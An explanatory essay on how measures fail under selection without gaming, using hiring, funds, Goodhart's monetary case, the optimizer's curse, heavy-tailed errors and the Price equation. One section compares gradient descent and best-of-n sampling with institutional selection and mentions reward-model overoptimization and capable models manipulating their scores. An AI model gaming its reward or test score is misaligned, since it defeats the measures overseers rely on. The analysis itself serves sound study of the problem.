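# Goodhart Effects from Selection Alone: How Measures Fail When Nobody Games Them

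## How a measure can fail when nobody games it

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become a worse guide to what it measures once people use it to make decisions. The usual explanation is gaming, where people find out what earns the reward and do that instead of the work. But this can also happen when nobody responds to the measure, because choosing the highest scorers favours both the quality the measure stands for and anything else that raises the score.

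Hiring by publication count can drive careful work out of a field even when every candidate is honest. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, quote the biologist Terry McGlynn, who had sat on several search committees and could not remember anybody looking at a candidate's papers; the number of publications and the standing of the journals decided the matter. In an invented example, some candidates work slowly, with large samples and repeated checks, and publish two papers a year, of which nine in ten hold up. Others work fast, with the small samples that are normal in their field, and publish four, of which four in ten hold up. A university committee that counts publications hires the fast ones. It gets twice as many papers per head but slightly fewer sound ones, 1.6 a year instead of 1.8. The slow candidates leave research, and the fast ones train students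 in their methods. After enough rounds of this, careful slow work has almost disappeared from the field, although no researcher ever worked differently because of the count.

In that story, the publication count is the *proxy*, or score, that the committee uses to choose. The *target* is what the count stands for, which here is reliable knowledge. The candidates are the *units*, the things that a chooser keeps, drops or copies. In other cases, the units may be investment funds, animals or computer models. *Selection* is a change in which units are present, or in how common each kind is, because of their scores. A *Goodhart effect* occurs when a proxy becomes a worse guide to the target because somebody uses it to choose or to reward.

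Both classic statements of the idea date from the 1970s. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, give the economist Charles Goodhart's wording of 1975, that an observed regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The psychologist Donald Campbell wrote in 1976 that the more a society relies on a quantitative indicator for its decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will distort the processes it exists to monitor. The version most people know, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from neither of them. FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*, a short reference entry on the term, traces it to Marilyn Strathern, who was writing about university audits in 1997. (Strathern's "target" is the thing people aim at, which is the proxy. Here the word means what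 the proxy stands for.)

Campbell had corruption in mind, but in Goodhart's account of the case behind his own law, nobody was trying to fool the Bank of England. He recalls in *Whither Now?* (1997) that his research at the Bank around 1970 found a fairly stable relation linking the amount of money people held to incomes and interest rates. The Bank used this as one argument for replacing its direct controls on lending with the use of interest rates. Within a couple of years the relation broke down. Goodhart blames much of the failure on the new regime, which encouraged banks to compete for deposits by offering far more attractive rates. He also noticed that in most developed countries the relation failed worst for whichever definition of money the central bank had picked as its indicator, and he turned this into what he calls a "jocular footnote". The banks changed their conduct for ordinary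 commercial reasons, so the law's founding example is neither selection nor gaming in any strict sense.

### Selection, gaming and the cases in between

The only condition for the selection-only route is that no unit changes its behavior because of the score. The people choosing may have a purpose, and usually do; the committee, for example, wants good scientists. Smaldino and McElreath compare the process to the evolution of the giraffe. Necks grew longer over generations because longer-necked giraffes got more food and left more offspring, without any animal stretching its neck. In their computer model of competing laboratories, methods deteriorate even though no laboratory ever cheats.

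In gaming, by contrast, people change what they do to raise the score. In 1902 French officials in Hanoi, afraid of plague, offered the public one cent for every rat's tail. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) recount in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* that rats without tails began to appear in the streets, perhaps left alive to breed, and that some residents started farming rats. These responses did nothing for the target.

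Honest adaptation falls between the cases of the committee and the rat farmers. A researcher who learns that committees count papers might split one long project into four short ones, or might simply work harder. In both cases the researcher's behavior has changed because of the score, so neither belongs to the selection-only route. But neither is deceitful, and working harder may well serve the target.

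In a mixed case, which is probably common, someone invents a trick on purpose, prospers because it works, and trains students who take it for normal method. Smaldino and McElreath point out that cheaters may invent such strategies, but the strategies can then spread through their consequences, which is why a few inventors are enough. They suspect that real science contains both strategic and innocent versions of poor practice, but concede that the available evidence cannot establish the proportions.

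From a distance all of this looks the same: more papers, fewer sound ones. To tell the routes apart one has to follow the units and ask whether the same laboratories became sloppier or whether sloppy laboratories became more numerous. (An identity called the Price equation splits the change in a population's average into those two parts.)

John and colleagues propose a single theory for the whole family of these failures. They argue that pressure on a proxy arises whenever the score has consequences for the units, through reward or selection, and the system is complicated enough that some causes raise the score without raising the target. The process then drifts towards those causes. This can happen without gaming. The units need not be human, conscious or "even active in any sense", since random variation will eventually produce whatever raises the score most easily. But the theory treats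 incentives and selection as two ways of doing the same thing, so it doesn't help identify which of them did the damage in a given case. It also predicts only pressure, which doesn't always make a measure fail. Some scores are causally tied to their targets and are hard to fake, and some keep ranking units correctly while the whole scale inflates.

How far selection can shift a population depends on whether the selected units are copied. Darwin's argument had three conditions, which Smaldino and McElreath apply to research methods: units vary, the variation affects which of them survive or reproduce, and offspring inherit it. *One-step selection* needs only the first two. A committee that fills one post chooses from a fixed pool, so it cannot hire anyone hastier than the hastiest applicant. *Repeated selection with inheritance* has no such limit. New units resemble those that were selected,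 with small differences, so each round starts from a pool shaped by the last, and the population can end up well outside its original range.

### Shortfall, weakened correlation and decline

People who say that a measure has failed may mean any of three things.

- *Shortfall*: the chosen units have less of the target than their scores suggested. A fund picked because it returned 15 per cent last year returns 9 per cent this year.
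- *Weakened correlation*: among the units kept, the score predicts the target less well than it did among all of them. Height says something about who in a town would be good at basketball, and much less about who is good within a professional league.
- *Decline*: the average level of the target in the population falls. A field in which six findings in ten held up becomes one in which four in ten do.

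The fund that disappointed its buyers may still have beaten the average fund, in which case buying it was the right decision. In *Goodhart Taxonomy*, the post on which his paper with Manheim builds, Scott Garrabrant says that when noise in the score is the only problem, the best policy is still to take the highest scorer and expect less than the score indicates. Similarly, height predicts little within the league partly because nearly everyone there is tall, but the players are still far better than the townspeople.

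Decline is harder to produce than either. Suppose the score is the target plus an error independent of the target. Then a unit with more of the target is at least as likely to clear any cut-off as a unit with less. After a single round of selection, the units that clear the cut-off must therefore average at least as much of the target as the original pool did.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds only a very weak Goodhart effect when errors are normally distributed. When errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the target's, extreme errors are common enough that score and target become negatively correlated among the top scorers. Even then, the top scorers as a group are no worse than the pool if the errors are independent of the target. One round of selection produces decline only if whatever else raises the score comes at the target's expense,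 as haste does in the hiring case.

The quality a measure tracks can decline without weakening its correlation with the measure. If every pupil in a school learns a little less each year, an examination can still rank them perfectly by how much they have learned.

### Four variants, and which of them need a cheat

The most widely used classification of Goodhart effects, by Manheim and Garrabrant, distinguishes four mechanisms. Garrabrant's earlier post illustrates each with an example from basketball.

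*Regressional* Goodhart is the effect of noise, and it occurs with every imperfect measure. If the score equals the target plus a random error, a very high score probably reflects a large positive error as well as a high target value. Height helps in basketball, but a random seven-footer is probably worse than the best player who is 6 feet 3.

*Extremal* Goodhart happens when selection reaches scores so unusual that the usual relation between the measure and its target no longer holds. Selecting for height, for example, would eventually reach Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record, who was 8 feet 11 because of a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk. The relation may have been only an approximation that worked in the middle of the range, or conditions may differ at the extreme, as when the wind exceeds an instrument's design speed and the readings come out too low.

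*Causal* Goodhart requires an intervention, as when someone sees that height and basketball skill are correlated and takes up basketball to grow taller. *Adversarial* Goodhart requires another agent with different aims, such as an aspiring professional player who lies about being tall.

Selection alone can produce regressional and extremal effects. Causal effects also require whoever uses the measure to act on the system, but nobody has to cheat. For example, a teacher who drills a class in general test technique weakens the link between two tests that used to agree. According to the post, the causal variant disappears when one merely picks among existing options, because picking an algorithm for its test results does not change how it performs. A mistaken causal belief still does harm under selection, but in a different form. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study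 of what happens when a language model's answers are optimized against a second model's ratings, gives the example of answer length. Long answers may tend to be better because informative answers run long. A rater that has learned to favour length will then pick longer answers that are no better, and in the data this looks much like the regressional case.

The adversarial variant mostly involves gaming, but selection alone can also produce it. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that a large and varied enough search space is bound to contain some elements that carry out adversarial strategies. For example, a committee that considers ten thousand candidates will eventually meet one who would have padded their CV whatever the committee counted, so it can select a cheat without having induced any cheating. They also expect the variants to appear roughly in order as optimization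 gets stronger, with regressional effects first and adversarial ones last, so good results under light use are only weak evidence that a measure will hold up under heavier use.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a reply to the post, objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be useful and that the regressional variant does not feel like something the original law was about. Both objections have some force. Garrabrant calls the adversarial mechanism the main one behind Goodhart's original law, but Goodhart's banks fit it only in the loose sense that their aims differed from the central bank's. And a regressional effect that produces only a shortfall is much milder than a collapse. The variant is still worth listing, provided that nobody counts a shortfall as evidence of decline.

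### Gradient descent, and why anyone compares it with institutions

A neural network is a formula with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. To train one, engineers choose a measure of error, such as how badly the network predicts the next word of a text. *Gradient descent* calculates which small changes to the parameters would reduce that error fastest, moves them all a short step in that direction, and repeats the calculation from the new position, often many thousands of times. Each round replaces the parameters θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where L(θ) is the error and η sets the size of the step. The network does not need to know about the error or want to lower it. The error is a proxy, because the engineers want a useful and honest system but cannot compute usefulness or honesty directly.

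Institutions have long used numbers to decide what to choose and reward, so their record is a natural place to look for warnings about training. John and colleagues put the objective functions of AI systems in the same table as school grades and wartime body counts. The lesson depends on which institution training resembles. If it resembles Hanoi, trouble begins when a model becomes capable enough to manipulate its score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* took this view of the adversarial variant, judging the models of 2022 too weak for it and warning that its results might not hold for stronger ones. If training resembles the hiring committee, the problem doesn't require that capability and can be present from the first step.

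The hiring committee seems the closer match because parameters have no intent to game a measure, but the committee picks among many candidates and leaves each as it was, whereas gradient descent alters a single network. Drawing a hundred answers from a finished model and keeping the best-scoring one is selection. Adjusting the model so that it gives such answers more often is, on the definitions above, a change within the unit. In an institution, adaptation and gaming are changes of this kind.

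## Statistical theory: what choosing the top scorers does

Most of the theory of one-step selection starts from the equation score = target + error. The error is everything that moves a unit's score without being part of the target, such as luck on the day, a lenient examiner or a fashionable research topic. In the simplest version, the error is independent of the target, so good and bad units are equally likely to get a lucky score.

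Suppose that target and error are independent, that each follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1, and that a chooser takes the highest scorer out of 100 units. The variances add, so the scores have variance 2 and a standard deviation of √2, about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's expected score is 2.51 × √2, or about 3.55. Target and error have the same distribution and count equally in the score, so on average half of the winner's score, about 1.77, comes from its target and the other half from luck.

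A chooser who could see the target directly would get an expected target value of 2.51. Choosing by the imperfect score achieves 71 per cent of that gain. In this model, that share always equals the correlation between score and target in the pool, which is 0.71 here. A noisier score raises the winner's expected score but lowers its expected target. If the error variance is 4, the expected score rises to 5.6 and the expected target falls to 1.1.

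If the chooser scores the same winner again, with fresh luck, the expected result is 1.77, half the first score, although the winner has not changed. This is *regression to the mean*, and it also means that the worst scorer will probably improve. In general, a unit's expected target value is m + k(s − m), where s is its score, m is the pool's average and k is the target's variance divided by the variance of the scores. Here k is one half. So when last year's best funds do worse this year, the drop alone is not evidence that their managers became worse at their jobs.

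### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) studies this shortfall in business decisions. Analysts estimate the value of several projects, and an executive picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if the estimates are unbiased, so that each is right on average for its own project, the chosen project will on average be worth less than its estimate. With three projects of equal true value and independent normal errors, the expected shortfall is 85 per cent of the standard deviation of the estimates. With ten projects it is 154 per cent.

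*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives the general proof in a few lines. Let A be the project with the highest estimate and B the project that is truly best.

1. A's estimate minus A's true value is at least A's estimate minus B's true value, because B is worth at least as much as A.
2. A's estimate minus B's true value is at least B's estimate minus B's true value, because A has the highest estimate.
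3. B's estimate minus B's true value averages zero, because the estimates are unbiased.

So the disappointment with A averages zero or more. The argument doesn't require the errors to be normally distributed or independent, though both properties affect the size of the disappointment. If two projects share a source of error, such as the same guess about how much oil lies under a field, their estimates rise and fall together, and luck has less effect on which one is chosen.

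Real differences between the projects also reduce the expected disappointment, but more slowly than the original paper reported. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction replaces figures that a simulation mistake had made too small. When three projects have true values one standard deviation of the error apart, the executive picks the best one 73 per cent of the time and the expected disappointment is 0.54 standard deviations, not the 0.22 first reported. When the values are two standard deviations apart, the executive picks the best one 92 per cent of the time and the expected disappointment is 0.21.

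Like any shortfall, the curse is an over-optimistic estimate, not a bad decision, as the statistician Andrew Gelman points out in his blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026). He also accepts a reader's comparison with the winner's curse in bidding, where the firm that bids lowest for a job has probably underestimated the cost. The firm loses money because it signed a contract at its own estimate.

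### Shrinking the estimates, and what one must know to do it

As a remedy, Smith and Winkler propose treating each estimate as noisy evidence and combining it with a prior, a distribution that describes the true values before anyone sees the estimates. In the normal model, this pulls every score towards the mean by the factor k. The winner's 3.55 becomes 1.77, and the predictable disappointment disappears. If all the scores are equally reliable, shrinking them leaves their order unchanged, so the chooser picks the same unit but has a more accurate expectation of its value.

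When some scores are more reliable than others, adjusting for noise can change their order. A comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a post that explains the paper, describes ten boxes of gold coins, each labeled with a number. One label is nearly exact and reads 50. The other nine are very noisy, which gives nine chances for a label to be far too high, and the highest reads 60. Those nine boxes each hold 45 coins, so someone who picks the highest number gets five fewer coins than they could have.

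Demski and Garrabrant give a more extreme case. The target is normal with variance 1, and the error is +10 or −10 with equal probability. Choosing the highest raw score finds a good unit among those that received +10. But someone who knows the possible errors can infer which one occurred and subtract it. A score of 11.2 almost certainly means a target of 1.2, and a score of −8.5 almost certainly means a target of 1.5, so the second unit is the better choice despite scoring almost 20 points less.

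Both corrections require information that the scores alone do not contain. Scores with a variance of 2 could reflect a target variance of 1.9 and an error variance of 0.1, or the reverse. Scoring every unit twice helps, because the correlation between the two sets of scores equals k if the errors are independent. But an error that persists, such as one due to a researcher's fashionable topic, will raise both scores and be mistaken for merit. Ben-Haim asks of the required probability distributions, "where do you get these"? Demski and Garrabrant add that the calculation often takes too much computation to carry out, and that its answer can be trusted only if the prior reflects the world well enough.

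Work on the problem continues because companies run many experiments and roll out the winners. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd and colleagues, 2026) lets the amount of shrinkage vary from one experiment to the next, which makes the result less sensitive to the prior. In simulations and in tests at Meta, the method removed more bias than existing ones, even when its modelling assumptions were substantially wrong. It still needs information about the errors.

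### Why the score predicts less among those who pass

If the chooser keeps the top 10 per cent instead of a single winner, the correlation between score and target is about 0.38 among the units kept, compared with 0.71 in the whole pool.

1. The cut-off for the top tenth of a normal distribution is 1.28 standard deviations above the mean. The scores beyond it lie close together, with 17 per cent of the original variance, or 0.34 instead of 2.
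2. Each target equals half the score plus a remainder that is independent of the score and has variance 0.5. Choosing by score leaves the spread of that remainder untouched.
3. Among the units that pass, the target's variance is therefore 0.34/4 + 0.5, or 0.585. The covariance of score and target is 0.34/2, or 0.17.
4. The correlation is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations: 0.17/√(0.34 × 0.585), or 0.38.

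Statisticians call this *range restriction*. Let r be the correlation in the pool, and let u be the standard deviation of the scores among those kept divided by that in the pool. The correlation among those kept is then ru/√(1 − r² + r²u²). The formula assumes that the target rises with the score along a straight line, with the same scatter around the line at every score, as in the normal model. In this example, u is 0.41.

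| Units kept | Average score | Average target | Correlation of score and target |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Top half | 1.13 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Top 10 per cent | 2.48 | 1.24 | 0.38 |
| Top 1 per cent | 3.77 | 1.88 | 0.30 |
| Top 0.1 per cent | 4.76 | 2.38 | 0.25 |
| Top one in a million | 7.00 | 3.50 | 0.19 |

The average target keeps rising as the correlation falls. An employer who checked a hiring test only against the people it hired would find a correlation of 0.38 and might scrap a test that was helping it hire better people. The correlation also falls very slowly. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, by El-Mhamdi and Hoang, proves that for a normally distributed target and error, the correlation goes to zero roughly in proportion to 1/√(2 ln(1/α)), where α is the fraction kept.

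### Why the tails matter

In a normal distribution, fewer than 1 per cent of the draws that exceed 4 standard deviations also exceed 5. *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, a mathematical blog post, explains why such thin tails protect the chooser. Extreme values of the target and of the error are both so rare that a very high score most likely comes from a fairly high value of each. Extremes are much less rare in a heavy-tailed distribution, so a very high score usually combines one enormous component with one ordinary one. If the error has the heavier tail, the enormous component is nearly always the error.

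Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, turned this into theorems about a chooser who keeps every unit above a cut-off and then raises the cut-off without limit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang had studied the correlation in the same setting. Together their results cover these cases:

| Error | Average target among those kept | Correlation of score and target among those kept |
|---|---|---|
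| Independent and normal; target also normal | Grows without limit | Falls slowly towards zero |
| Independent and exponential; target between 0 and 1 | Levels off above the pool's average | Exactly zero beyond a certain cut-off |
| Independent power law, with a much heavier tail than the target's | Returns to the pool's average | Turns negative, then approaches zero |
| Independent power law, with a lighter tail than a power-law target's | Grows without limit | Approaches 1 |
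| Dependent on the target | Can fall without limit | No general rule |

The correlation is negative in the power-law case because units with lower targets tend to exceed the cut-off by more. A unit with a lower target needs a larger error to reach the cut-off. With normal errors, a unit that needed a large error usually exceeds the cut-off by very little, so units with higher targets tend to exceed it by more and get higher scores. With exponential errors, the expected excess is the same for every unit. With power-law errors, the expected excess grows with the error needed, because an error above 10 is often above 15 as well.

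For example, suppose that half the units have a target of 0 and half have a target of 1, that the error's density falls as the fifth power of its size, and that the cut-off is 10. A unit with target 1 needs an error of 9 to pass, while a unit with target 0 needs an error of 10, so the unit with target 1 is 1.52 times as likely to pass. About 60 per cent of the units that pass therefore have target 1, compared with half of the pool. But their average score is 13.0, while the units with target 0 that pass average 13.3, so within the selected group a higher score is a sign of a slightly worse unit. At a cut-off of 100, only 51 per cent of the units that pass have target 1, so selection barely improves on the pool.

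Stricter selection can thus do harm even when the result is still no worse than a random draw. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's power-law case with a bounded target, the average target first rises as selection becomes stricter, then falls sharply back towards the pool's average. From such cases they conclude that if score and target have a correlation of 0.9, keeping less than the top 49 per cent may be counter-productive, and that keeping the top 1 per cent safely would take a correlation of 0.99995. This rule is too severe as general advice. In the normal model, with a correlation of only 0.71, stricter selection keeps helping past one in a million. When their target also follows a power law, the damage starts only at around one unit in four million, far beyond the rule's limit. The correlation in the pool is not enough to determine how strict one can safely be, because that also depends on the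 tail, which consists of events too rare for most choosers to have seen.

A commenter on the post objected to the name "catastrophic Goodhart", arguing that ending up where one started is not a catastrophe. One of the post's two authors replied that the name echoes "catastrophic forgetting", in which a network loses one skill while learning another, and that nothing worse was possible under their assumptions.

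### Why decline needs a trade-off

That reply is correct, whatever the tails of the distributions look like. Let p(t) be the chance that a unit with target t clears the cut-off. If the error is independent of the target, a unit with a higher t needs less luck to clear it, so p(t) never falls as t rises.

Two units drawn at random from the pool have targets t and t′ and chances of passing p(t) and p(t′). The unit with the higher target has at least as good a chance of passing, so the product (t − t′)(p(t) − p(t′)) cannot be negative. The average of this product over all pairs is twice the covariance between a unit's target and its chance of passing, so that covariance is zero or positive. The average target among those who pass equals the pool's average plus this covariance divided by the overall pass rate, so it cannot be below the pool's average.

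The proof assumes a single round of selection with the same cut-off for everyone, units that do not change, and a target with a finite average. It also covers picking the highest scorer of n units, including n answers from a language model, since a higher target value never lowers a unit's chance of scoring highest. Complete independence is not necessary if better units are never less likely to pass.

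The average can decline only if some better units are less likely to pass than some worse ones, as careful researchers are when a committee counts papers. A fixed budget can create this trade-off between score and target, since time spent writing another paper can't be spent checking the last one. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell built a model on this idea, in which an optimizer whose objective includes only some of the things people value sacrifices all the others. One objection, raised in a comment on *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, is that the model rules out changes that improve some things without making others worse. Selection might find some of those changes too, so a fixed budget doesn't guarantee a decline.

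The trade-off can also be invisible in the average scores. Suppose that half the laboratories in a field are careful, with a target of 1, and score exactly 1. The other half are sloppy, with a target of −1, and their errors are +4 or −4 with equal probability, so they score 3 or −5. The score is unbiased for both kinds, and careful laboratories score higher on average. But with a cut-off of 2, only sloppy laboratories pass, because their scores vary more, and the average target drops from 0 among all laboratories to −1 among those that pass.

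El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that raising the cut-off can make the average target value among those who pass fall without limit. In their worst case, the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the target, but its tail is heavier for units with lower target values. Checking the measure for bias or unequal variance would not reveal the problem.

Kwa and colleagues offer a milder example with normal errors. Target and error are independent at first, the error has variance 4, and stricter selection brings in ever better units. Then the error disappears for every unit whose target is more than one standard deviation from the mean. Making the measure more accurate for the best units ruins the selection, because only middling units now have the luck to reach the highest scores. (They put the limiting average target at 0. It is in fact 1, since among the middling units the error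 still favours the better ones, but either way the gain stops.)

The main question about these theorems is therefore how often real errors are independent. A review of *When is Goodhart catastrophic* argues that they usually are not. For instance, smiling faces normally indicate happy people, but they would not in a world with far more lifelike dummies than humans, and that failure does not resemble random noise. Neither does the error in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's simulated recommender system. Its user gradually comes to prefer whatever the system has shown, and the test used to choose among 100,000 versions of the system underestimates how fast this happens. Test score and true performance had a correlation of 0.8 across the versions, but the version with the best test score had a true performance of 986, when the best available was 56,539.

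### How selection makes unrelated traits look opposed

Selection can also create the appearance of a trade-off, which makes real ones harder to identify in the field. In a hypothetical pool of 100 applicants for research posts, 25 are both fast and careful, 25 are only fast, 25 are only careful, and 25 are neither, so speed and care are unrelated. A committee hires everyone with at least one of the two qualities. Half of the 50 fast researchers it hires are careful, compared with all 25 of the slow ones, because it rejected every applicant who was both slow and careless. Among the staff, speed and care therefore have a correlation of −0.5.

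Statisticians call this *collider bias*, because two causes, here speed and care, meet in a single outcome, and looking only at cases with that outcome creates a misleading correlation between them. The same happens in the normal model to target and luck, meaning the error in the score. Their correlation is zero in the pool and −0.71 among the top 10 per cent, since a unit that passed with a modest target must have been lucky. Score and target still have a positive correlation of 0.38 in that group. Their covariance equals the target's variance plus the covariance of target and error, or 0.585 − 0.415. Score and target become negatively correlated only when the negative term is larger, as it is with power-law errors.

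So a survey showing that the most prolific professors are the least careful would not establish that speed comes at the expense of care. It also would not show that hiring by speed had lowered the standard of care, since in the example the share of careful researchers rose from half of the applicants to two thirds of the staff. To find a real trade-off, a study would have to include the rejected applicants, or make researchers work faster and check whether their findings hold up less often.

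## The Price equation: separating selection from change within units

The *Price equation* splits any change in a population's average into a part due to selection and a part due to change within the units. George Price published it in 1970 as a result about genes and later extended it to populations of any kind. The earlier proof that one round of selection with independent errors cannot lower the average target used only the selection part, which is all that remains when the units themselves stay the same.

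### Deriving the equation

Take a population of laboratories and a trait z, such as rigour on a scale from 0 to 1. The derivation that Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, sets out needs these quantities for each laboratory:

- q is its share of the population at the start.
- q′ is the share of the later population that descends from it. A laboratory that simply survives counts as its own descendant.
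- w = q′/q is its relative success. A value above 1 means that its share has grown.
- z is its rigour at the start, and z′ is the average rigour of its descendants.
- Δz = z′ − z is the difference between the two.

The equation follows from these definitions in five steps.

1. The average at the start is the sum of qz over all laboratories.
2. The later average is the sum of q′z′.
3. Since q′ = qw and z′ = z + Δz, the later average equals the sum of qwz plus the sum of qwΔz. With E for an average over the starting population, that is E(wz) + E(wΔz).
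4. Subtracting the starting average gives a change of E(wz) − E(z) + E(wΔz).
5. Shares add up to 1 at both times, so the average of w is 1. E(wz) − E(z) is therefore the same as E(wz) − E(w)E(z), which is the definition of the covariance of w and z.

The result is:

change in the average of z = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

The covariance is the selection term. It is positive when more rigorous laboratories are more successful, negative when they are less successful, and zero when success has no linear relation to rigour. The second term is the average change within units, weighted by each unit's success. Biologists call it the transmission term, because in their examples it usually describes how offspring differ from their parents.

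Mann (2025), in *The Price Equation Since Price*, illustrates the two terms with a shopper buying apples. If she takes only the good ones, the apples in her basket are better on average than those in the shop, and the whole difference is in the selection term. If she spoils the apples by handling every one before choosing, the damage to the ones she buys goes into the second term.

### The same decline from different causes

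Suppose that three laboratories have rigour 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, an average of 0.6. Laboratories that publish more get more funding, and after ten years the first laboratory has one descendant, the second has two and the third has three. The average number of descendants is two, so the laboratories' relative success is 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. Each descendant copies its parent's methods exactly.

The average of w times z is (0.45 + 0.60 + 0.45)/3, which is 0.5. Subtracting the starting average of 0.6 gives a selection term of −0.1, and the within-unit term is zero. Average rigour has fallen from 0.6 to 0.5, although no laboratory has changed its methods, closed or shrunk. Gardner points out that selection doesn't require competition for scarce resources, only that some lineages grow faster than others.

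If all three laboratories succeed equally and each cuts its rigour by 0.1, the average again falls to 0.5, but now the fall lies wholly in the second term. Other combinations give the same result:

| Relative success | Change in each laboratory's rigour | Selection term | Within-unit term | Change in the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 | 0 | −0.10 | 0 | −0.10 |
| 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 | −0.10 | 0 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
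| 0.75, 1.0, 1.25 | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.10 |
| 1.5, 1.0, 0.5 | −0.20 | +0.10 | −0.20 | −0.10 |

In the last row, selection favours rigour, but the average still falls. Someone who saw only the averages might blame the funder for rewarding haste, even though the funder's choices halved the decline.

Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, produced the same ambiguity with 1,000 simulated singers over 20 generations. Each new singer learned from five singers of the previous generation. In one version of the simulation, singers with simpler songs attracted more learners. In another, learners chose their teachers at random but forgot some of what they had heard. In the third, complicated songs brought prestige and more learners, but forgetting outweighed that advantage. Songs became steadily simpler in all three versions, and the curves of average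 complexity look almost identical.

Some experiments remove one of the terms by design. In a transmission chain, each participant reproduces a story or a tune for the next, so everyone has exactly one successor and the selection term is zero. Nettle reports that such chains still produce grammatical regularities and the rhythms common in real music. In another experiment, the public chose among computer-generated tunes, and the copying introduced no bias. Those tunes also became more like real music, but through selection.

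The selection term can also be written as the slope of the best-fitting straight line relating success to the trait, multiplied by the variance of the trait. For the three laboratories, the slope is −1.67 and the variance of rigour is 0.06, so the selection term is −0.1. If every laboratory had the same rigour, the variance would be zero and selection could not change average rigour, however much the funder rewarded haste.

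This also means that we cannot assume the first round's figure will hold in the next round. If the three types again multiply by one, two and three, average rigour falls from 0.5 to 0.43, a smaller drop than before, because the careless type already makes up half the field. That calculation needed an assumption about success in the second round, which the Price equation does not supply. *A stochastic version of the Price equation* explains when such assumptions are enough. With only two types, the average determines the whole distribution, so a forecaster can apply a known rule for success round after round. With more types, the forecaster must make a further assumption, for example that the trait stays normally distributed.

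### When selection and within-unit change interact

In the table, every laboratory in a row changes by the same amount. Suppose relative success is again 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, but the most careful laboratory cuts its rigour by 0.2, the middle one cuts it by 0.1, and the least careful one, which has little left to cut, doesn't change. The average falls from 0.6 to 0.433, with a selection term of −0.1 and a within-unit term of −0.067.

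It would be natural to conclude that selection lowered rigour by 0.1. But if the three laboratories had succeeded equally, their own cuts would have brought the average down to 0.5, so selection made a difference of only 0.067. This problem leads Okasha and Otsuka, in *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change*, to a version with three terms:

change in the average of z = Cov(w, z) + Cov(w, Δz) + E(Δz)

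Here the terms are −0.1, +0.033 and −0.1. The sum of the first two is the difference selection made, and the sum of the last two is the difference within-unit change made. The middle term belongs to both, because the laboratory that cut its rigour most also had the fewest successors. The two differences add up to the whole change only when the middle term is zero.

Selection's contribution is harder to determine when units disappear. Suppose the most careful laboratory closes, the other two have relative success of 1 and 2, and each of those two cuts its rigour by 0.1. The average falls to 0.3. Selection accounts for 0.2 of the fall if the closed laboratory would also have cut its rigour by 0.1, and for 0.233 if it would have kept its standards. Price's two terms are the same either way, since a unit with no descendants has a weight of zero in the second term. For a causal question, Okasha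 and Otsuka prefer to give such a unit the change it would have undergone had it left descendants, but nobody can observe that change.

### What the two terms leave open

A negative selection term shows that careless laboratories did better, but not that carelessness was the reason. A fashionable topic might bring in money and also attract newcomers with little training, so that low rigour and success go together without either causing the other. Okasha and Otsuka use the philosopher Elliott Sober's distinction between selection *of* a trait, which requires only the association, and selection *for* it, which requires the trait to cause the success. A Goodhart effect through selection has a different requirement, which is that the score affected which units did well.

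Luck can also produce a nonzero selection term. Suppose a funder tosses a fair coin to decide which of two laboratories survives, one with rigour 0.9 and the other with 0.3. If the less rigorous one wins, the selection term is −0.3. Gardner avoids this by using each unit's expected success, averaged over all possible outcomes. Both laboratories then have the same expected success, so the selection term is zero.

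Expected success is hard to estimate from a few units, even when they are the whole population. *The Generalized Price Equation* (van Veelen, 2024) compares two genetic disorders, one affecting a person in a thousand and the other a person in a million. Complete British birth records for a few years would include thousands of cases of the first, enough to estimate a new patient's chance of surviving to adulthood. They might include only a handful of cases of the second, and would then be a poor guide to the next patient's chances even though they leave nobody out. Similarly, if a country has only three large laboratories, data on all three would give a poor estimate of a large laboratory's expected success.

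The within-unit term combines everything that changes a unit or makes its descendants differ from it. A laboratory's rigour might fall because its head has started splitting papers to raise the count, because new students have misunderstood a procedure, or because an experienced technician has retired. The term does not separate these causes, and it also includes honest improvements, which have the opposite sign. Labels for the term can therefore mislead. *Quantifying the Selective, Stochastic, and Complementary Drivers of Institutional Evolution*, which applies the equation to online communities, calls everything outside the selection term "stochastic forces". Under that label, a change would count as random even if a community's members had deliberately rewritten their rules.

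### The dispute over whether the equation means anything

According to *The early rise and spread of evolutionary game theory*, Price told the biologist W. D. Hamilton around 1973 that his equation was less useful than he had thought, because it did not distinguish selection pressure from the properties of the population. The selection term is the product of slope and variance, so a value of −0.1 could come from a strong preference for haste in a nearly uniform field or a weak preference in a very varied one.

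The economist Matthijs van Veelen is a persistent critic of the equation. Gardner recounts that van Veelen and colleagues compared it to the footballer's joke that a team wins by scoring more goals than its opponents, which is true but uninformative. Gardner replies that a child learning the game would need to be told this. He argues that the equation provides a general definition of selection, while predictions require models with more specific assumptions. *The Value of Price* takes a middle position, arguing that the equation describes evolutionary change but does not by itself explain it.

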